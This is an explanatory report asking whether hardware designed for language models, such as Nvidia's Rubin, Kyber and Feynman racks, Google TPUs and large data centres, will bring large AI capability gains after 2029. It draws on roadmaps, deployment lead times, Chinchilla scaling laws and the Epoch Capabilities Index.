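# Will hardware built for training AI models bring large capability gains after 2029?

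## What is being predicted, and what would count as a large gain?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set these numbers by training. Thousands of chips process text and other data for months, adjusting the parameters a little at every step, until the model predicts the data well. Engineers now plan the chips, the racks that hold them, the networks between the racks and the buildings around them with such models in mind. This hardware takes years to design and more years to arrive in bulk, so one forecast is that models built after 2029, when the new hardware is in place, will be much more capable.

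### Terms

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure an accelerator's speed in FLOP per second and the total work of a training run, called its training compute, in FLOP. Training runs fall well short of the peak speed on the data sheet. The accelerators must regularly pool their results, and thousands sit idle until the slowest finishes, as Semiconductor Engineering's *What Do LLMs Want from Hardware* describes. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves.

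Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the developers' software adjusts it based on how well it does. Inference means running the finished model to produce output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

While a model runs, its parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory placed beside the accelerator. HBM costs roughly ten times as much per bit as ordinary memory, and the largest models need far more of it than one accelerator carries. Manufacturers therefore build scale-up systems, in which a group of accelerators (for example, 72 in one rack) is linked so tightly that it can work as one large chip. A slower scale-out network connects these systems across a site.

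### The forecast and its supporters

The forecast is a chain of three claims:

1. Companies are redesigning hardware for language models.
2. The redesign gives more useful computing for the same money or power, or it makes larger models practical.
3. Models trained after 2029 are better by a large amount as a result.

The strongest case for large gains is that hardware designed entirely for language models would reach training only late in the decade. Nvidia released its H100 accelerator in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year, so the H100's designers made their choices before anyone knew how much language models would dominate demand. According to Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a server of eight H100s holds 640 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and the first of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks holds 14 terabytes. Nesov expects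 about 110 terabytes in a later rack, Rubin Ultra, and 590 in a system of eight linked racks from the generation after that, Feynman. That system would have about 900 times as much memory that can act as one as the H100 server. Earlier Nvidia chips also worked only twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, whereas on Rubin the ratio is 4.4, which Nesov interprets as a bet that developers will pretrain even the largest models in 8-bit. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he expects most of the Rubin Ultra racks to be in place in 2029.

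The question is based on the premise that current hardware was not built for training AI models, which is truer of whole systems than of individual chips. The H100 chip already had special support for the transformer, the 2017 network design behind language models. But its designers did not foresee how many accelerators a single model would use at once.

No single work seems to argue for the whole chain. Different people believe different parts of it, with varying degrees of evidence.

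Few dispute that hardware is being redesigned for AI. Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer and now a vice president for Google's Gemini models, told the Hot Chips conference in 2025 that language models can make use of more of everything that hardware offers. An opinion column in Semiconductor Engineering, which reports the talk, gives two reasons why the large cloud companies and OpenAI build their own accelerators: they avoid Nvidia's profit margins, and they know their own models and can fit the hardware to them. Only the second reason counts as redesign, because a thinner profit margin makes computing cheaper whatever the chip's design. Inference may come to take 80% of data-centre work, according to a guess in the same column, in which case designers who follow demand will design mostly for inference. Their chips could still help with training, since much of the work in reinforcement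 learning consists of the model generating its attempts.

At least one good measurement supports the claim that redesign yields more useful computing than the specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two successive 72-accelerator racks on a model of 1.6 trillion parameters. Based on the specifications and hourly cost, the newer rack should have done at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar, but at its best it did 2.31 times as much. SemiAnalysis explains that memory capacity works like a threshold, and the newer rack had enough to run the model in an arrangement that had not fitted before. This is a peak figure for inference, so it shows that system design can matter a good deal more than chip speed, but not that it does so in training.

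*Model size scaling* comes closest to making the whole argument. For each year from 2023 to 2031, Nesov estimates how large a model that year's scale-up systems could serve at a tolerable speed, and how large a model the available training compute would justify. His estimate of total parameters rises from 10 trillion in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion in 2031. But he thinks that from 2028 on, the limit is pretraining compute rather than linked memory. If he is right, the most distinctive benefit of the redesign arrives shortly before the forecast period.

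The claim that models will be much better *because of* the redesign has the fewest defenders, and panels of forecasters have provided little evidence about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected 92 gigawatts of very large data centres worldwide by the end of 2030, against 36 in 2024. That forecast covers the amount of hardware but not how much better the hardware will suit its task. A guess from the same panel about that improvement wouldn't settle the question either. Its median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

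### Better than what?

"Models after 2029 will be much better" can mean that the models of 2031 will be much better than those of 2029. Few people who expect AI companies to keep spending would deny this, and it doesn't require redesigned hardware. In 2024, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by the research institute Epoch AI, projected that a network of American sites drawing 2 to 45 gigawatts could support training runs of 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP. That projection depended mostly on power and the number of chips.

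It can also mean that the models of 2031 will be much better than they would have been if hardware had improved only at its usual rate. This is the question that matters, because only this comparison measures how much designing hardware around language models has helped.

The overall gain in capability after 2029 can differ from the gain due to new hardware. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it did before. If so, the models of 2031 might seem only modestly better than those of 2029 even if the new hardware helped a lot, because they would have improved even less without it. Conversely, a company that doubled its spending every year could make impressive progress on ordinary chips, and none of that progress would come from redesigned hardware.

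Nesov's own inputs show how much there is to disentangle. He imagines a 2028 model pretrained on 3 gigawatts of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for 2×10^28 FLOP, and a 2031 model pretrained on 11 gigawatts of Feynman accelerators, for 2.2×10^29 FLOP. In both cases he assumes three months of training at 40% utilisation, so these cancel, and the elevenfold increase splits into two factors:

11 ≈ 3.7 (more power) × 3 (more FLOP per unit of power)

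The larger factor comes from building more hardware. Better chips do account for the threefold gain, although Nesov had to guess Feynman's speed. But that gain spans two generations, and chips have long improved with each generation without anyone designing them for language models. The forecast covers only the part of the gain that exceeds this usual improvement, plus whatever the larger scale-up systems contribute beyond raw speed.

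### A year as the yardstick

To say how much is "a large amount", one needs a scale for the ability of models. The most convenient is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from its results on many benchmarks, that is, standard tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which borrows from the statistics of examinations. Every model has a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

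expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s is the slope of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models far above that level all score nearly 100%, so the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and because the benchmarks overlap, models from different years end up on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

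Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's data of early September 2026. The rise may have sped up since then. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* gave the best score of any model as 173 in late November 2026. That is 23 points above GPT-5's 150 in under sixteen months, or nearly 18 points a year. But a rate between two endpoints is less reliable than a line through many models, and Epoch re-estimates its scores as new results come in, so 14 to 15 points a year remains the safer figure.

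A sensible threshold is one year of frontier progress beyond trend. Hardware designed for language models brings a large gain if the best model of 2031 scores at least 15 points higher than the best model would have scored without that hardware. If progress has in fact sped up, a year is worth more points and the threshold rises accordingly. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 12.5 points higher than GPT-5, which was released ten months earlier. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. If that relationship still held, a 15-point gain would mean tasks eight times as long.

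The measurements are too imprecise to support a lower threshold. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than a gain of three or four points.

A commenter on Nesov's post guesses that the 2031 model will be smarter than the 2028 model by about as much as Anthropic's Mythos 5 is smarter than the average of two of its predecessors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. That gap is 11.5 points on the yardstick, using Fable 5's score for Mythos 5 because the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports. At the current rate, the frontier would rise by 42 points in three years. The guess therefore implies that all the growth in pretraining from 2028 to 2031, including the extra power, would add less than one year of progress at the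 current rate. One reason is that the commenter expects a severe shortage of fresh training data. The guess leaves out what reinforcement learning and better algorithms would add. It is only a guess, but it is about the nearest thing there is to an estimate of the forecast's final claim, and it does not favour the forecast.

A gain of 15 points might also happen in either of two ways. New hardware might lift a limit once, so that models jump ahead by a year and then improve at the old speed. They would be a year ahead in 2031 and still a year ahead in 2035. Or new hardware might make progress permanently faster. If models gained 18 points a year instead of 15, their lead would grow by 3 points a year, reach 15 points after five years, and keep growing. The two would be hard to tell apart at first, because a jump spread over two years looks the same as a permanent acceleration until it ends.

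Even if capabilities accelerated, that alone would not show why. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks for changes of pace in four measures of capability, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. The clearest candidate so far is the change in 2024. Models that reason at length before they answer, whose skill comes largely from reinforcement learning, began to appear that September. The best score among them has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. A new training method is a more plausible explanation for the difference than any new chip.

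Some critics doubt that the bend was real. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the index's intervals, as they do with IQ. Developers also build benchmarks with current models in mind, so the ECI and METR's time horizon could show the same acceleration because they share the same flaw. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects to using a single scale, since some tests are trivial for humans and hard for models, and tries measuring four separate skills instead. Counting gains in years makes the measure depend less on what a point means, but it does not help if the trend line is an artefact. Epoch AI also warns that developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being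 excellent at its speciality.

The ECI does not measure cost, which is its most awkward omission for a question about hardware. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, beat its predecessor by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Because the ECI is built from scores, it can reflect the better result but not the saving. Better hardware may well help mostly by lowering costs, and it will raise the ECI only to the extent that developers spend the savings on larger models, more training or longer reasoning.

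## Which hardware changes are coming, and when can they reach models?

The forecast depends on timing as much as on engineering. If it takes two years to fill a data centre with new racks and train a model on them, racks that first ship in 2028 can't be used to train a model released in 2029.

### Larger groups of accelerators

Nvidia's Hopper-generation accelerator, the H100, went into servers of eight. For the next generation, Blackwell, Nvidia moved to the NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. It kept the same rack design, called Oberon, for the Rubin generation, which began shipping in 2026. Oberon's planned successor, Kyber, holds 144 accelerators. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes the version Nvidia showed in March 2026, which has two banks of 18 trays with four accelerators in each tray. The accelerators exchange data through 72 switch chips,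 and both plug into a midplane, a large circuit board in the middle of the rack.

Nvidia then plans to join eight racks into one scale-up system. Eight Oberon racks of Rubin Ultra accelerators make the NVL576, and eight Kyber racks of Feynman accelerators make the NVL1152. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to build the NVL576 only in small numbers for testing.

The number in a rack's name can refer to either accelerators or dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside each accelerator. SemiAnalysis earlier used "NVL144" for a Rubin rack with 72 accelerators of two dies each. Kyber first appeared as "NVL576" because it has 144 accelerators of four dies each.

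Copper wires connect everything inside these racks. Copper is cheap, but at such speeds it carries a signal only a metre or two, so engineers pack the accelerators densely. Connections between racks need optical links, with a device at each end that converts electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia's prototype of a 576-accelerator Blackwell system uses plug-in modules as the converters, but SemiAnalysis priced a similar design and found that the modules made it too expensive to run. Nvidia's alternative is co-packaged optics, which puts the converter in the same package as the switch chip.

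Google has used optical links between racks for years, and its Ironwood generation connects up to 9,216 TPUs in one scale-up system. But each TPU has direct links to only six others, so data for a distant TPU must pass through those in between. Nvidia's switches keep every accelerator about equally close to every other, which helps most with mixture-of-experts models, where any token may need parameters stored on any accelerator.

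### Power, cooling and specialised chips

Denser racks need more electricity and give off more heat. *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts power use at about 40 kilowatts for a Hopper rack, 120 for a Blackwell rack and 600 for Kyber as Nvidia first planned it. Air can't carry away that much heat, so from Blackwell on, liquid flows through plates attached to the chips. According to iXBT, refitting existing buildings to supply 600 kilowatts to a single rack will be almost impossible, so operators will have to build new ones.

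Nvidia wants to supply such racks with direct current at 800 volts. A 600-kilowatt rack draws 750 amperes at that voltage, half the 1,500 it draws at 400 volts. The heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, so the same cable loses a quarter as much. This change may also be late. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site that relays SemiAnalysis at third hand, 800-volt equipment will ship in large volumes in 2028, and co-packaged optics will enter mass production in 2028 or 2029.

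Some of the new hardware is meant for running models. Nvidia has begun shipping racks of processors designed by Groq, a company that specialised in inference chips. Each Groq chip has 500 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory and no HBM. It is far slower at arithmetic than an Nvidia accelerator, so it would be a poor choice for pretraining. But it generates tokens quickly, because that depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory, so it might still help with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs ordinary processors to run simulations and check the model's code. Patel and colleagues describe a new liquid-cooled Nvidia rack that holds 256 of them.

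### Sites planned around a single training run

Accelerators in a synchronous training run pool their results after every step, so using a whole site for one run requires a fast network between its buildings as well as enough power. Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centres for this. It announced one in Wisconsin in September 2025 and another in Atlanta that November, with two-storey halls to shorten the cables. Amazon's Project Rainier, in Indiana, began operating in October 2025 with nearly half a million Trainium2 accelerators for Anthropic. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, to reach more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030.

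Microsoft has also linked the two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, with a dedicated fibre network so that they can work on one job. Light in fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal between the sites takes at least 5 milliseconds each way. This is slow compared with links inside a building, so developers must arrange the training so that distant sites exchange data less often or compute while they wait. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, but companies now plan for multi-site training when they choose locations.

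### The roadmaps

The table gives the latest dates for the three main lines of accelerators. For Google and Amazon, these are the dates when cloud customers could start using the chips.

| Company | Generation | Accelerators in the largest scale-up system | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper | 8 in the standard server | Late 2022 |
| Nvidia | Blackwell | 72 | Winter of 2024–25 |
| Nvidia | Rubin | 72 | August–October 2026 |
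| Nvidia | Rubin Ultra | 576 (eight racks of 72), in small numbers | Planned for 2027; Kyber racks of 144 reportedly 2028 |
| Nvidia | Feynman | 1,152 | Planned for 2028 |
| Google | Trillium (TPU v6e) | 256 | December 2024 |
| Google | Ironwood (TPU v7) | 9,216 | November 2025 |
| Google | TPU 8t | 9,600 | Announced in April 2026 for later that year |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | 64 | December 2024 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | 144 | December 2025 |
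| Amazon | Trainium4 | Not announced | Announced in December 2025 without a date |

Nvidia's Rubin chips are shipping, though perhaps not yet in bulk. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Rubin earned Nvidia nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, and that Google, Microsoft and Oracle already run it in their clouds. *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports industry talk that a shortage of HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, has delayed large-volume shipments to the first half of 2027. Both accounts can be true, because $20 billion was less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter.

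### Has Kyber slipped?

Nvidia originally planned to ship Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks in the second half of 2027, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Unveils Development On ‘Kyber’ Rack-Scale Generation*. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis said Kyber would be delayed by more than a year, to 2028. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* attributes the delay to the midplane, which manufacturers struggle to produce without defects.

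SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had dropped a plan to put two Oberon racks back to back as a substitute, after cloud companies objected to the awkward shape and the extra work of running it. It said Nvidia had also cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra and kept a two-die version, which delivers roughly half the computing performance. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* adds that the eight-rack NVL576 would probably also be late, or appear only in tiny numbers.

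If all this is right, Rubin Ultra becomes a much smaller step than originally planned. The planned rack had 144 accelerators with four dies each, or 576 dies. A rack of 72 two-die accelerators has 144 dies, the same number as the Rubin rack that Nvidia already sells.

Nvidia disputes the report, but only in general terms. The company said its roadmap was intact, but Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, did not address the Kyber delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Suppliers in Taiwan said a delay was unlikely to alter the roadmap for the chips themselves (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack*). In November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, called the roadmap "on track" in Nvidia's quarterly results. None of these statements gives a date for Kyber.

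There is some evidence against parts of the report. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* still described Rubin Ultra as a four-die chip, though this may be based on the older plan. Nvidia has also announced a "Kyber Galaxy" for launch in 2027, but MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* describes it as a 72-accelerator Rubin system for use in orbit. Its launch would not be evidence about the 144-accelerator rack.

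The Kyber rack seems likely to be delayed. All the press reports of a delay trace back to SemiAnalysis, so having several of them adds little evidence, but Nvidia could have settled the matter by naming a date and has not. Rubin Ultra will probably ship first in 72-accelerator racks, with Kyber following about a year later.

### From design to released model

Chip design comes first, and outsiders rarely see how long it takes. Nvidia's deal with Groq offers a rough measure. In late 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's designs and hire most of its staff. Nvidia's engineers had no input into the first Groq chip that Nvidia sells, and its successor is a minor revision. According to Patel and colleagues, the LP40, part of the Feynman platform, will be the first Groq chip that Nvidia designs closely with its own accelerators. If Feynman ships in 2028, the first jointly designed product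 will arrive two and a half to three years after the deal.

That interval somewhat supports the forecast. If designers began adapting chips to reasoning models when they appeared in September 2024, those chips would reach customers from 2027 on and affect models somewhat later.

OpenAI's largest Blackwell-generation site, in Abilene, Texas, is a completed example of the rest of the path. The data-centre company Crusoe constructed the buildings there.

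- **March 2024:** Nvidia announces Blackwell.
- **June 2024:** Construction starts at Abilene.
- **Winter of 2024–25:** Nvidia makes its first production shipments of Blackwell.
- **June 2025:** The first Blackwell racks arrive at Abilene.
- **September 2025:** The first buildings are in operation.
- **2026:** Crusoe's target for the full 1.2 gigawatts, two years after construction began.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.

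Astra's release came 30 months after Blackwell's announcement, about 21 months after the first shipments and 15 months after the first racks at Abilene. This example assumes that OpenAI trained Astra on Blackwell, at least partly at Abilene. The dates fit that assumption but don't prove it. How the last 15 months were divided is also a guess. If pretraining took three months, as Nesov assumes for future models, that leaves a year for filling the site with racks, reinforcement learning and testing.

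Other models used Blackwell sooner. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex using 72-accelerator Blackwell racks and released it in February 2026, about 14 months after the first shipments. A developer can move later stages of training to new hardware before it has enough to pretrain a new flagship model. A range of 14 to 21 months from first shipments to release is therefore more sensible than a single figure.

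First shipment is also a better date to count from than announcement. Nvidia put Feynman on its roadmap in March 2025, and counting 30 months from then would put a Feynman-trained model in September 2027, before the chip exists. The next table adds 14 to 21 months to the expected first shipments, assuming that Feynman, like Blackwell and Rubin, ships in the second half of its scheduled year.

| Hardware | First shipments | First important models |
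|---|---|---|
| Rubin | August–October 2026 | October 2027 to July 2028 |
| Rubin Ultra in 72-accelerator racks | Second half of 2027 | September 2028 to September 2029 |
| Kyber racks | 2028 | March 2029 to September 2030 |
| Feynman, on schedule | Second half of 2028 | September 2029 to September 2030 |
| Feynman, one year late | Second half of 2029 | September 2030 to September 2031 |

Feynman could thus serve a few models at the end of 2029, but its first flagship model is more likely to appear in 2030. Even the 2030 date assumes a smooth start, which may be difficult because UDN expects this generation to introduce a new manufacturing process, power delivery through the back of the chip, and dies bonded directly on top of one another, all at once. UDN also reports doubts about whether Nvidia will keep to these specifications now that Huang, who pushed suppliers to adopt new materials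 about every year and a half, has left.

The largest training run on a hardware generation comes later than the first one. Nesov's example of a 2028 model uses 3 gigawatts of Blackwell, which first shipped more than three years earlier, and he pairs Feynman with a 2031 model. Production rates partly explain the delay. In late 2026 Nvidia was making more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, according to MarketBeat. At Blackwell's 120 kilowatts per rack, a one-gigawatt site can power about 8,000 racks, so filling it would take about eight months at that rate, even if every rack went there. Old accelerators also stay in use. Kress said customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

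Nesov's 2025 notes expected most of the Rubin Ultra racks to be in place in 2029, but his 2026 post on model sizes moved this to 2028. The two dates may apply to different racks. If Rubin Ultra ships in the old 72-accelerator racks in late 2027, companies could install most of them during 2028. Kyber racks that first ship in 2028 would not be in place in large numbers until 2029. The 2029 date is the relevant one for developers who want the additional linked memory of Kyber racks.

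Installation is speeding up. The large cloud companies put Rubin systems into production in about one month, half the time Blackwell needed, according to Nvidia's figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. In October 2026 Nvidia also presented containers that hold Rubin racks with the cabling and cooling already fitted. It claims these cut installation from six months to as little as 14 days, with deliveries from early 2027. Foxconn plans to make up to 70 containers a month in Houston. At seven racks each, that would be 490 racks a month, about half of Nvidia's current output. If Nvidia's claim holds, the containers could shorten the intervals in the table by several months. But the 14 days apply only to sites that already have their power and cooling supply, and the containers don't shorten training.

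### Lead times for buildings and chip factories

Preparing the site can take longer than any step Nvidia handles. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to go from planning an AI project to deploying the model, for different amounts of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented accelerators | Under $30 million | Almost none |
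| Its own accelerators | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment grows 10,000-fold (four tenfold increases) and the lead time grows by four to five years. This is the basis for Epoch's rule that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time.

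Epoch concludes that growth in computing will slow. Investors don't know what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so they will expand perhaps tenfold at a time and look at the returns before they pay for the next step. Each step takes longer than the one before, so they wait longer for the evidence. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch's best guess is 2035, because the delays accumulate.

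The rule has exceptions. The best one comes from Epoch itself, which notes that xAI built Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Epoch also considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months. Investors have been less cautious than Epoch expected, at least on the supply side. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers grew from $119 billion to $390 billion within two quarters of 2026, with multiyear memory contracts accounting for most of the latest increase. Companies that order this far ahead can have the chips, memory and buildings made at the same time instead of one after another.

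Lead times mainly limit what anyone can still change about the hardware available around 2029. A company that decided at the end of 2026 to build a new advanced chip factory would get chips from it in late 2030 or 2031. The accelerators that train the models of 2031 will therefore come almost entirely from factories that already exist or are under construction. Very large sites for Feynman likewise need to start by about 2027 to be ready when the racks arrive in bulk. Their builders must provide for Feynman's power needs before Nvidia has settled the design.

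### Before and after 2029

Much of the hardware redesign will reach models before 2029. Racks of 72 accelerators, liquid cooling, and sites planned for a single training run, such as Rainier, already have. Links between distant sites are in place, and Google's TPUs already work in scale-up systems of thousands of chips. Rubin and the racks of ordinary processors for reinforcement learning should reach models in 2027 or 2028.

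The first models trained on Rubin Ultra will come out in late 2028 or 2029, close to the cutoff. Kyber racks, 800-volt power at scale, Feynman, and Hyperion at its full planned size will probably contribute mainly to models released in 2030 or later.

Nvidia's ninefold increase from 8 accelerators per system to 72 comes before the forecast period. Kyber only doubles that number, to 144. Nvidia may build a few 576-accelerator systems for testing, but the next large increase after Kyber is eightfold, to 1,152. That increase depends on optical switches that Nvidia has yet to produce in volume for this purpose, and Patel and colleagues consider that part of the roadmap "highly likely to shift".

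## How does better hardware become a better model?

If a developer trains the same model on the same data with racks that are twice as fast, the result is the same model, finished sooner and at lower cost. The model gets better only if the developer spends the saving, and there are five main things to spend it on:

- more pretraining for the same money or power
- more reinforcement learning
- longer reasoning each time the model answers, or the same reasoning at a lower price
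- more experiments, in which researchers look for better training methods
- models too large for today's scale-up systems

Larger models depend mostly on linked memory. The other four depend on how much arithmetic the hardware can do per dollar or per watt, and some of them gain far more from extra arithmetic than others.

### More pretraining

A model's loss measures how wrong its predictions of the next token are on average, so lower is better. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted a formula for the loss to many training runs. It became known as the Chinchilla law, after one of the team's models:

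L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss of the finished model.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data.
- A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink.

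Developers can only reduce the part above E, which is called the reducible loss. How fast it falls with training compute C follows in five steps:

1. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C = 6ND. With a fixed C, a larger model leaves less compute for data: D = C/(6N).
2. The reducible loss is then A/N^a + B(6N/C)^b. As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises.
3. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b.
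4. Solving for N gives a best model size proportional to C^(b/(a+b)), and a best amount of data proportional to C^(a/(a+b)).
5. At these sizes both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), so the reducible loss does too.

Hoffmann's team estimated a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which makes the combined exponent about 0.154. Four times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 19% (4^−0.154 = 0.81), and ten times the compute cuts it by 30%.

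Those estimates are now mainly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found a clearly higher value of b. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues fitted the same formula to two newer sets of training runs, their own at Meta and another group's, called Farseer. The percentages in the table follow from the exponents.

| Fit | a | b | Cut from 4× compute | Cut from 10× compute |
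|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's team, 2022 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 19% | 30% |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 22% | 34% |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, 2026 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 20% | 31% |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs, 2026 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 16% | 25% |

Ten times the compute removes between a quarter and a third of the reducible loss, but the reducible loss is a small part of the total. With the 2022 constants, the best model for 6×10^25 FLOP has about 340 billion parameters, trains on 30 trillion tokens and reaches a loss of 1.803, of which 0.110 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 1.770, a drop of less than 2%.

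Even the split between reducible and irreducible loss is uncertain. The Chinchilla law treats the effects of model size and data as independent, and Videau and colleagues found that it errs most when one is large and the other small. They raised the sum of the model-size and data terms to a power below 1, which reduced the average error on three large test runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. With their version, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss on their own runs by only 21%. But the estimate of the irreducible loss also falls, from 1.75 to 1.14, so there is more loss to remove. They point out that none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, and the irreducible loss can't be determined until one is.

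*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) likewise found that flexible statistical methods fit the data better than the Chinchilla formula, though the exponent on compute only moved from 0.178 to 0.16. The law is a good guide to the direction and rough size of the gain. The main risk is extrapolating so far, since the largest of Videau's test runs used about 10^22 FLOP and Nesov's imagined model of 2028 would use two million times as much.

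### From lower loss to higher scores

A 2% drop in loss can noticeably raise test scores. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how the score depends on training compute, release date and developer. Because a score can't exceed 100%, they used log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers.

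Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%. Four times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 62%.

For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold at the frontier over the period. This is good evidence that pretraining compute matters. But after adjusting for date and developer, models at the 10th percentile of compute efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match those at the 90th. With a spread that wide, a fourfold hardware gain would be hard to spot in any single release.

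Most of these models also came out before developers did much reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning seems to strengthen the link between pretraining and performance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss consistently performed better after reinforcement learning, and that the relationship became more regular as the amount of reinforcement learning grew. Pretraining loss predicted performance less well before reinforcement learning. A hardware gain spent on pretraining therefore still improves the model after the later stages of training.

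### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no law as well established as the one for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of accelerator time to look for one. They trained models on maths problems with answers that software can check, and tracked the pass rate, the share of correct attempts on problems that the models had not trained on. It followed an S-shaped curve:

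pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute needed to achieve half the possible gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first half of the study's longest run, which took 100,000 accelerator-hours, predicted the second half well.

The ceiling limits what faster hardware can do. If s = 2, close to the 2.01 that Khatri and colleagues measured in one comparison, a developer who has used compute M has half of the possible gain. Four times the compute, from faster hardware, would raise this to 94%. Another fourfold speed-up would add little, raising it to 99.6%.

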